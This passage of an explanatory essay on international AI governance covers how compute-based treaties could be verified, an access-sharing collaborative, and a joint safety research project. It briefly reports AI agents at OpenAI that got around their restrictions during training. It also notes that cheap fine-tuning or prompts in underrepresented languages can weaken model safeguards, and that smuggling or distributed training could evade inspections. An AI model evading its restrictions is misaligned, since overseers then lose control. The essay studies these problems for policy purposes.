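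The bargain looks much harder to strike for AI. The laggard would have to stop competing for an advantage that both sides regard as decisive, and then trust a permanently stronger rival. The gap may also be too small. If American and Chinese systems perform almost equally well, as Abiri's figures suggest, China may be only one discovery behind and prefer to race.

### Why inspectors would count computing power

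AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that verifying an agreement on a dangerous technology usually depends on measuring an essential ingredient, such as uranium in nuclear inspections. For AI, the usual candidate is the compute used to train a model.

Belfield gives practical reasons for this choice. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but developers often learn that only after training a model, or even after releasing it. A large run is also hard to hide. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, released four years earlier. Belfield cites an estimate that another increase of that size was possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

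Inspectors who knew where all the large collections of chips were could be fairly confident that nobody was secretly training a model with 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as the level at which several governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny. If a chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days, but one with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

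Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from weighing uranium. If someone diverts uranium to a weapon, the plant has less uranium than its records show. But a chip used for a forbidden training run stays in its rack, so a count would not reveal the violation. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were being used for.

### Checking without exposing secrets

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union verified some agreements with satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Ho and colleagues therefore expect that the parties to AI agreements would need to agree on how to verify them.

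Companies will worry about their secrets as much as governments do. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. An AI company has at least as much to lose, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Belfield wants checks that reveal as little as possible, and most of them would not involve the model.

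| Check | What inspectors would learn | What they would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of advanced chips, each with its own ID | Who owns the chips and how many | What the owners do with them |
| Timing a chip's reply to a signal | Whether the chip is roughly where it should be | What it is computing |
| Sending a chip a random computing task | Whether the chip is free or busy | Whether its other work is allowed |
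| Examining randomly chosen chips on site | Whether anyone has tampered with them | What happens at undeclared sites |
| Testing the model | What the model can do | Whether the developer has a stronger one |

The timing check uses signal speed to establish a chip's maximum distance. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within ten milliseconds, counting travel both ways, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, which makes the chip's location harder to fake than with GPS.

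The random task shows whether a chip has spare capacity. A chip that fails to finish the task in time may be taking part in an unreported training run, but it may also be busy with permitted work. The auditor does not see what the chip is running, so the result means little until the auditor compares it with what the operator has declared.

Inspectors on site could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If someone had tampered with one chip in a hundred, a sample of 300 would include at least one tampered chip about 95% of the time, however large the data centre. Belfield suggests limiting visits to this kind of check, so that inspectors could verify the remote monitoring without looking at the company's research.

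Testing the model itself is the most informative kind of inspection, but also the riskiest for the model's owner, because it requires some access to the model and perhaps to its weights. An inspectorate could avoid this risk by counting chips and leaving the tests to national institutes, but other countries would then have to trust those institutes.

Ho and colleagues also suggest that automated monitoring, perhaps by AI, might allow closer inspection of large training runs without exposing secrets. A program, rather than a foreign inspector, would examine the run and report only whether it complied. Both sides would have to trust the program and its hardware, and each would have a strong incentive to tamper with them.

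### When a little computing power is enough

Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. Several developments could weaken the method even if the largest runs keep growing.

The cost of training a given model falls over time, as the 2023 paper noted. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to a tenth, the company with 1,000 chips in the earlier calculation would need 289 days instead of almost eight years. After another cut of the same size, it would need only 29 days. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest projects. But cheaper training is a reason to lower it, as Trager and colleagues recognised for the IAIO's licences, and a lower threshold would soon give inspectors far more sites to watch.

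Smuggling makes small sites more worrying. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be a little over 5,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half, or in less than two months if better algorithms had cut the requirement to a tenth.

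Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, would weaken the checks for big buildings and heavy electricity use. A developer could divide 100,000 chips among a hundred ordinary-looking data centres. A registry would still count the chips if their owners had registered them. Belfield also suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it harder to connect them into a large cluster. A developer could partly get around this limit by using a training method that needs less communication.

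Developers also use a great deal of compute after training, which measures of training compute leave out. A finished model can give better answers if it runs longer on each problem, and a company can run many copies at once. A rule that counted all compute would cover this, but inspectors would then have to monitor the data centres that serve ordinary customers and judge which uses were dangerous.

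Some dangerous changes to a model need almost no compute. Gomes cites 2024 research in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to weaken a commercial model's safeguards. An inspectorate could not detect that by monitoring chip use. Inspections would also not cover models already in circulation, and Gomes notes that Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

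### What could start soon and what would take years

Research from 2025 and 2026 generally treats verification as possible but unfinished. The least intrusive steps could begin early. Belfield argues that a basic chip registry would need reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), all of which could provide them. An agency could also immediately check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised.

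Remote checks on chips would need trials first, and some would need features built into new chips. Belfield regards visits to data centres as a long-term goal and warns that building the institutions may take years or decades. He points to the slow growth of the IAEA's inspections as encouragement. This is less reassuring for AI, because a method that takes thirteen years to develop may measure the wrong thing by the time it is ready.

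Gomes would rely more on hardware. Chips would produce evidence of what they had been used for, a process called attestation, and people could continue to share open models. The paper calls for a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's to oversee this. But existing chips would remain in use for some time, attestation would have to work on a very large scale, and governments could abuse a system that monitors computing.

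An agreement to stop developing the most powerful AI would demand even more of inspectors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. Scher acknowledged that it would be difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors can look for 100,000 chips, but a few researchers may be able to work on a better algorithm without any equipment that inspectors could count.

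## The case for a partnership that widens access to advanced AI

The Frontier AI Collaborative, the third institution proposed in the 2023 paper, would be a partnership of governments and companies that gives more countries access to advanced AI. It would offer governments something they want, while an inspection agency would ask them to accept limits on AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that the partnership could rely on existing developers because frontier systems are so expensive to build.

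The Collaborative has two purposes that conflict. It should spread useful AI as widely as it can to help poorer societies, but to persuade governments to join an agreement, it has to withhold AI from those that refuse.

### People whom the market serves poorly

Ho and colleagues give three reasons companies may neglect the people who could benefit most from AI. The products may not suit them, because a model handles their language badly or reflects other people's values. The price may be too high. Companies also restrict access to protect their secrets, often letting customers send questions to a model but not examine or change it. A researcher in Ghana might therefore be unable to adapt such a model to diagnose a local disease.

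The Collaborative could fund new products, subsidise prices and negotiate deeper access. Member states and international development programmes would finance it, and it would work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need.

### Access as a bargaining tool

The other purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to reward governments that accept limits on AI, including on its military use, and to stabilise rivalry between states. The reward resembles the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled, except that an international body, rather than the leading state, would share the technology. To stabilise rivalry, the Collaborative would have to be a neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Development Authority, a post-war proposal for an international body to control nuclear technology.

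The Collaborative could also use its AI for defence. Its experts would get a head start on studying the threats other advanced systems would likely pose. They could use its models to repair security flaws in power grids, detect disinformation campaigns or check whether companies were following the rules. Ho and colleagues think this would be especially useful if training became so cheap that many people could build dangerous models.

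A government that can buy a similar model from a company, or download one free, has little reason to change its military plans in return for access to the Collaborative's. For access to work as a reward, the Collaborative would need to offer something scarce, such as a large amount of computing power or a supply that no single government could cut off.

### Vaccines, grants and reactor fuel

The AI equivalent of Gavi's bulk vaccine contracts might be a single contract for a tutoring service that forty education ministries could use. The company providing it would gain a large, reliable customer, and the ministries would pay less than if each bargained alone.

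Gavi also uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to pay for a product before anyone has developed it. Suppose a speech model for farmers who speak a minor language would cost $12 million to develop and $1 per user per year to run. Four million farmers would each pay $1.50 a year. The developer would make $2 million a year after running costs and need six years to recover its investment, by which time the model would be badly out of date. If donors promised to add $3 to each of the first four million subscriptions, the developer would make $14 million in the first year. The donors would spend $12 million, but only if the model passed an agreed test and farmers used it.

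This method suits products that donors can specify in advance, such as a model that transcribes speech or recognises a crop disease with a given accuracy. Donors would find it much harder to write a test for a general-purpose system whose best uses nobody has thought of yet.

Guterres describes another of Gavi's methods, vaccine bonds, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Donor countries make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi spends the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years. Guterres suggests similar bonds for AI infrastructure such as data centres. They would probably suit power lines and internet cables better than data centres,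 because donors might still be paying for AI chips many years after the chips became obsolete.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion in grants since 2002, in over 100 countries. National bodies design the programmes, independent experts review the proposals, and further payments depend on meeting agreed targets. A similar fund for AI might make one payment to a country for a plan to train staff and the next after it had trained them. Good targets are hard to choose, however. A health programme can count the patients it treats, but the number of people who have finished an AI course is weak evidence that a hospital or a farm works any better.

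The IAEA's fuel bank gives countries with nuclear power stations one less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which can also enrich uranium for a bomb. These countries can usually buy fuel abroad, but they could build a plant in case a supplier stops selling to them for political reasons. The bank reduces that risk by holding a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which suits reactors but not weapons.

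The AI equivalent would be guaranteed access to a capable model, or to computing power, for any country that a foreign supplier had cut off. The American order that blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that such cutoffs are a reasonable worry. Countries with this guarantee might feel less need to train frontier models themselves. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model in reserve would soon be outdated. The Collaborative would have to keep getting new models from the leading companies, whose governments could block the supply. The reserve would therefore need a promise from the American government, and probably the Chinese one, as well as contracts with developers.

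### When access is not enough

People need more to benefit from AI than from a vaccine, which works even if the patient can't read. Ho and colleagues warn that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone", and they doubt that the Collaborative would promote development as effectively as other programmes. For example, a donor might help a village clinic more by paying for reliable electricity than for a diagnostic model.

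Later evidence supports this objection. The UN's scientific panel published its second thematic brief, on AI capacity-building, in November 2026. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports some of the brief's figures. In 2026, some two billion people, nearly a quarter of humanity, still had no internet access. In the second quarter of that year, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South.

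Many governments are also unprepared. According to Guterres's report, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. For the lowest tier, it recommends a minimum package of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation. Access to models would supply only one part of that package, perhaps the easiest to get.

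The objection is strongest against a Collaborative that only buys access. Ho and colleagues anticipated this and wanted the Collaborative to have the staff or partners to provide education and infrastructure and to support local businesses. But that would make it a general development agency with an interest in AI, and the World Bank and existing UN agencies could arguably do the same work.

### What open models have changed

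In 2023, Ho and colleagues assumed that many societies would depend on a few companies for suitable AI. The UN panel's brief describes more options. Countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel found that developers could adapt language models at modest cost by combining open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

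This weakens the paper's three reasons for the Collaborative to different degrees. Restricted access is largely solved when developers can download and alter a model. Price matters less too, although somebody still has to pay for the computers to run it. Suitability remains the most serious problem. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, mentions substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some of them, users can also get round a model's safety protections more easily. A model that is safe in English may therefore be less safe in a language its developers never tested.

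The best use of the Collaborative's money has probably changed as a result. Buying subscriptions to frontier models made more sense when there were few alternatives. The panel now says data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment. A good collection of recorded speech in a neglected language can improve one model this year and another next year, whereas a subscription lasts only as long as it is funded. The Collaborative could also pay native speakers to write tests for their languages, which would help governments decide what products to trust.

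### Models that are useful and dangerous

The other objection is that the technology is dual-use. A general-purpose model strong enough to transform a country's research might also help someone design a weapon, and Ho and colleagues point out that it is hard to stop people from imitating a widely available model or copying its weights. The problem is greatest for defensive uses, which would probably need the most capable models.

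Ho and colleagues would limit the danger by giving the Collaborative a clear mandate, restricting the movement of its models' weights and ensuring that members understand the risks. The Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Excluding them would make it safer but less useful for bargaining, because a promise of military restraint is most valuable from a state that might not otherwise show restraint.

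The danger is much smaller if the aim is development. The panel reports that AI applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. A program that identifies diseased cassava leaves is of little use to a terrorist. The Collaborative could spread many such products freely while keeping its most powerful models on its own computers. For defence, it could scan a hospital's software and send back fixes without giving anyone the model that found the flaws. This would deliver much of the practical benefit, though it would not satisfy governments that want control of the technology.

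### Sharing chips, models or profits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a later and broader study by GovAI researchers (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), distinguishes three things that countries could share: the resources for developing AI, such as data and computing power; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. The 2023 paper contains little about sharing money, which could come from taxes, company profits or shares in AI companies. The great advantage of money is that recipients can spend it on electricity or schools if they need those more than AI.

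Governments of countries with leading AI companies may prefer to share access. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials have promoted access to American AI abroad as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. These exports also create customers for American companies. Products exported for these reasons are still useful, but their supply depends on the exporter's foreign policy.

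The GovAI researchers also warn that when access is used as a reward, a powerful state could use it to push a weaker one into policies against the weaker state's interests. They observe that people who want countries to shape their own technology would see this as a drawback, while a government that wants influence may see it as an advantage. Giving recipient countries real power on the Collaborative's board would reduce the risk of such pressure, but the leading states might then contribute less.

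Dennis and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing might be redundant because the market will spread AI anyway. By early 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1 were available in most countries. The later figures on use suggest that availability has not been enough. They recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications that serve development goals, while governments discuss more ambitious schemes. This is sensible because these measures are worth having even if the bargaining never works.

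### Money proposed and money committed

The UN's main proposal is a Global Fund for AI. Guterres's 2025 report suggests an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move up from the lowest tier over two to four years. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). The financing milestone that the UN marks as completed on its page for *Objective 5.9* was only the submission of the 2025 report. In late November 2026, allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal by Guterres.

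Guterres's report suggests that technology companies could voluntarily donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, reaching the AI fund's $3 billion target would take $6 trillion of transactions. Guterres hopes to match the success of a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, the fund would need more than twenty years to reach its target.

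Other announcements are larger but no firmer. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. Guterres warned in his report that many details of such plans were still preliminary and that several had no clear source of money. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026 and met in October to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). It will start in five countries. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) gives a figure of $1 billion, which is the amount the partners aim to raise rather than money they already have.

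Development banks and individual governments already pay for particular projects. More than 20 countries, including China, have also offered help in kind by nominating centres for a UN-supported network that will share expertise, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. These efforts are scattered and much smaller than the headline figures.

### Shared processors for small countries

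At the November 2026 summit in Barbados where Guterres called for a framework on AI risks, participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The pools were meant to give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no funding figures. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more but did not commit them to do so.

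There is a good economic argument for sharing chips. Suppose ten small countries each need 50 chips on average but 200 at their busiest. Separately, they would have to buy 2,000 chips, which would cost $60 million at $30,000 each. If their busy periods rarely coincided, a shared pool of 800 might be enough, at a cost of $24 million. There would also be little danger of anyone using the pool to train frontier models, because 800 chips would need about ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, on the figures used earlier for inspections. People could still use the chips to adapt an existing model for harmful purposes, so the operators would need to check who their customers are.

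Somebody would also have to decide where to put the shared chips and whose work comes first. A country that disliked depending on an American company might also object to depending on its neighbour. And the pool would provide only computing power. At a 2025 session on a possible global alliance for computing, which drew lessons from Gavi, speakers stressed that countries would also need investment in skills and local talent, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*.

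Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was as concerned about being able to switch AI off as about getting it. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. A small country would struggle to get such a clause from a large company on its own, but a partnership that bought on behalf of many countries could put it in every contract.

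## The case for a joint research project like CERN

A partnership that buys AI for many countries can only supply systems as safe as developers know how to make. The AI Safety Project, the fourth institution in the 2023 paper, would try to improve that knowledge. Ho and colleagues describe an institution with a great deal of computing power, where skilled engineers and leading experts in AI and other fields would work together to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Companies would agree to let the project study their models.

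The project proposed in the paper would do only safety research, so it could publish most of what it learned. Many later plans for a "CERN for AI" would also build frontier systems, which raises much harder questions about who may use them and whether the project would end up racing AI companies.

### Research that everyone can use

The project would study what dangerous things models can do, how to train them to behave better, and how to monitor deployed models and respond to accidents. Because countries disagree about the risks, Ho and colleagues expect that the American and British governments, AI companies and civil-society groups would have to start it. Membership should broaden later, so that developers elsewhere accept the results. The project would publish its safety findings but could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, to give countries another reason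 to join.

The economic argument is that safety research is a public good. Suppose a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies $40 million in losses from accidents. None would pay for it alone, though together they would save $200 million. If each contributed $20 million to a joint project, each would be $20 million better off. But a company that contributed nothing could still use the published method, so each has a reason to wait for the others to fund it.

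Companies already have a good reason to work on making models follow instructions, because customers pay more for models that do. They have less reason to study harms that fall mostly on strangers, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, so a joint project would add most in that research.

The literature review *International AI Institutions* reports an objection to a large AI safety project from Kaushik and Korda, who argue that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while researchers have thousands of different ideas about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. This is a good argument against putting everyone under one director with one plan, but a weaker one against a shared facility where many teams pursue their own ideas, which is closer to how CERN works.

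### How CERN and ITER are run

CERN had 25 member states in 2025. Each sends two delegates to the governing Council but has only one vote. Together the members pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, and each member's share depends on its national income. CERN employs fewer than 3,000 staff, who mostly build and run the machines. The experiments depend on more than 10,000 visiting scientists, most of whom remain employed by universities and institutes in their own countries.

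ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. They contribute mostly by supplying components made by their own industries, which keeps the money in their own economies but makes the reactor hard to assemble on time. The first test of the machine was previously scheduled for 2025, but in 2024 the project's managers proposed starting research operations in 2034. An AI project delayed by nine years would be studying systems that were no longer in use.

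ITER shows that the United States, China and Russia can belong to the same research project. Russia remained a member after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024.

CERN is an awkward model for safety research, though, because its members share one enormous machine, whereas safety research consists largely of smaller experiments that groups can do separately. Training a frontier model is much more like building a collider. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of training does not depend on how many people in each country will use the model, so countries that share the cost can afford a better one. The comparison with CERN therefore supports joint development better than it supports the Safety Project, which may help explain why so many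 later plans proposed joint development.

### Studying a machine that belongs to someone else

CERN owns its collider, but the Safety Project would need companies' permission to study their best models. Ho and colleagues worry that companies will refuse, because outside researchers might copy a model's weights, imitate it by collecting its answers, or work out how the company built it. Any of these could also spread dangerous technology.

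Their partial answer is to give researchers only as much access as their work requires. People who test a model for dangerous abilities, or attack it to find weaknesses, can often do so by sending it questions through an interface. Interpretability researchers, who try to trace what happens inside a model, need the weights but may not need the newest model. The project could also restrict its membership, keep sensitive information in separate teams and review results before publication.

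Companies have since accepted the first kind of access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American government's AI safety institute test major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested a model from each company before release. METR's investigation of the 2026 incident at OpenAI also suggests that a company will sometimes let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure.

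These arrangements were voluntary, however, so companies could limit the access they granted. To find out what a determined criminal could do with a model, an evaluator may need a version without the usual safeguards and enough time to learn to use it well. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A legal right to test would also help a Safety Project, but testing is the easiest part of its work to arrange.

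Open-weight models have made access less of a problem for research on model internals than it seemed in 2023, because researchers can study them without the developer's permission. Abecassis and colleagues write that open models generally trail the best closed ones by more than six months, though some trail by only about three months in certain abilities. They also expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing open models once these become dangerous enough, so the project could not rely on new open models indefinitely.

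Older models are still a poor substitute for new ones when the danger is new. The agents that got around their restrictions at OpenAI were systems in training and testing, and a laboratory with only last year's models might have missed the behaviour. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, think that checking a finished system is too late, because a model's abilities may improve rapidly during training. If they are right, safety researchers need access to the training itself, and companies will be most reluctant to give that access.

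The companies' worry about theft is reasonable, but their security has been weak. Belfield cites a 2024 scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of protection for model weights. No company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so it would probably be safer for the project's researchers to send their experiments to the companies' computers and take away only the results.

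### Where the researchers would come from

The second worry is that the project would take safety researchers away from AI companies. Ho and colleagues think these researchers may do better work close to the people building the systems, and a company that lost them would have less expertise when deciding whether to release a model. The loss would matter less if many of the project's recruits came from outside AI safety, as Ho and colleagues hope.

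Researchers could also hold dual appointments, keeping their company jobs while working or advising at the project. CERN's visiting scientists do something similar. But universities are usually happy for their physicists to publish, whereas an AI company may not want an employee to reveal a flaw in its product. Dual appointments would also make the access problem worse. Anthropic would have good reason to object if a researcher employed by OpenAI could examine its newest model's internals. The project could limit these researchers to their own employer's models and to open ones, but then the leading experts could not compare the most important systems.

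Ho and colleagues add that the problem may shrink if safety work becomes a routine practice, separate from research and development. A company could then keep the people who apply known methods while researchers at the project looked for new ones. This seems plausible for standard tests, but much less so for problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

Abecassis and colleagues treat the same movement of people as an advantage. They want to attract leading researchers with good salaries and a more responsible project, and they hope companies will become more responsible in order to keep their staff. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return. If the best safety researchers did leave companies for the joint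 project, the companies would still have the most powerful models but fewer people who knew how to make them safe.

### Plans to build frontier AI together

A joint laboratory that built its own models would not have to ask anyone for access to them. The most radical proposal for such a laboratory is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues want a treaty under which one highly secure facility would do all the world's advanced AI development. The United States and China might lead an initial coalition, but every country could join and share the benefits.

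MAGIC's researchers would start with models of roughly GPT-4's ability and look for designs that were just as capable but provably safe. They would build stronger models only after finding such designs, would do so slowly, and would stop if they could not prove a model was safe. The facility would be cut off from the internet, and scientists would work in separate groups under strict secrecy. Member states would receive results such as medical discoveries but would not necessarily see the research.

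Outside MAGIC, governments would forbid training runs above a limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues had proposed requiring licences under the IAIO. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation. A run at the limit would take 29 days on 1,000 of the chips assumed earlier for inspections, so inspectors would have to watch many fairly small data centres. They would have to watch even more as the limit was lowered to keep up with better algorithms, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

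The researchers also acknowledge that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be harder to secure. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the ban. They also seem too confident about secrecy. They cite the Manhattan Project, where about 130,000 people worked without the public learning its purpose, but Soviet spies had penetrated it.

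The European plans described in *International AI Institutions* are more open and much less restrictive. Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, wanted a collaboration in which data and knowledge would flow freely. Charlotte Stix proposed a small headquarters with a network of affiliated laboratories that would do most of the research. LAION, an open-source AI group founded in Germany, called for the United States and its allies to build a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, overseen by democratic institutions. Anyone could use the resulting open models, which would help research, but nobody could withdraw a model that proved dangerous.

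On 2 December 2026 seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission. They will combine public computing power with private investment in a laboratory that will work on frontier models, to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese suppliers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) says the laboratory will be non-profit. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and says the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

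That budget is substantial for research but small for frontier development. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost about $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. EFAI will probably have to look for cheaper methods rather than try to match the largest American runs.

The more ambitious 2025 blueprint is for "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computers but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues think these countries must choose between depending on American or Chinese AI, which a foreign government could cut off, and using less of it and falling behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers can keep some technological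 independence by working together.

The bridge powers would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and could receive access in proportion to their contributions. This idea is borrowed from CERN. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Nobody else would have to stop developing AI.

Computing power is the plan's weakest point. In October 2025 the United States had about fourteen times as much AI computing power as the other six G7 countries combined, according to the blueprint. The plan relies on having five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. But the European Union only opened its call for seven gigafactories in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), so the 2027 date looks very optimistic. The partners would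 depend less on American models, but they would still need American chips and so would remain exposed to American export controls.

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier AI projects. Agreements with adversaries would come after that.

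| Plan | Who may join | What it would produce | Who would control the models | Ban on outside development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | A few governments, companies and civil-society groups, then many more | Safety methods and tests | The companies that own them | No |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | Advanced AI with proven safety | The consortium | Yes, above 10²⁴ operations |
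| LAION's facility | The United States and its allies | Open models | Anyone who downloads them | No |
| EFAI | Seven founding states, the Commission and private partners | Frontier research | A non-profit laboratory | No |
| Bridge-power partnership | Countries with strong AI research but no frontier programme of their own | Frontier models | The founding members | No |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Frontier models | Governments and companies together | No, but it would absorb other projects |

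### Would a joint project slow the race?

A joint project could slow the race by leaving fewer competitors. If the leading developers all worked in one laboratory, none of them would need to cut a safety test short for fear that another would release first. *Taking control* (2023), a later statement of the MAGIC plan, makes this depend on a worldwide cap on computing power, which would let researchers work without a rival catching up. Belfield's plan might partly slow the race by merging the American and allied projects. But it would leave China out, and Beijing might find a single Western project more threatening than several competing companies.

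Without a ban or a merger, the case for a joint project is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues argue that their partnership could start a "race-to-the-top" for talent and give its members more influence in negotiations about AI. Its members would also have different interests, which would make it harder for any one of them to keep the technology from everyone else. These are reasonable hopes, and a partnership free from shareholders' demands could more easily wait when a model seemed unsafe.

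But the same plan promises its members stronger economies and armed forces, and urges them to act quickly before the opportunity closes. Governments that join for those reasons will be unhappy when the laboratory delays a model. Emmanuel Macron plainly wanted Europe to compete when he said of its AI efforts at the Paris meeting in December that "we can win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He was closing a conference at which eight companies had promised to work together on AI projects, separately from EFAI.

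In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard may give up if it is far enough behind, so a partnership that brought the bridge powers close to the frontier could also turn countries with little chance of winning into real competitors. The model has only two players, so it can't show what a third would do, but it gives some reason to doubt that another frontier developer would calm the others. A joint development project without a ban would probably add a competitor, so independence from the United States and China is a better argument for it than safety.

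The Safety Project would not add another competitor to the AI race as long as it kept to safety research, but its results might still speed up the race. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, more controllable model could also make the largest models much more powerful. The project would need to review such findings before publishing them, although its work is called a public good mostly because it would be published.

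Verification research would be a good place to start, because each side benefits when its rival has the technology too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends international cooperation on it and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such explosions, but it came into force in 1990, after they had agreed on how to check compliance.

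## The case for several overlapping bodies, and what later writers did with the four models

Governments have so far built parts of the four institutions in different places, with a scientific panel at the UN, a reporting scheme at the OECD, a network of national testing institutes and a European research laboratory. Some researchers expected a patchwork like this, and some prefer it to one large agency. The 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues is compatible with either view, because it allows for merging some of its proposed institutions and for giving the work to existing bodies.

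### Who used the four models

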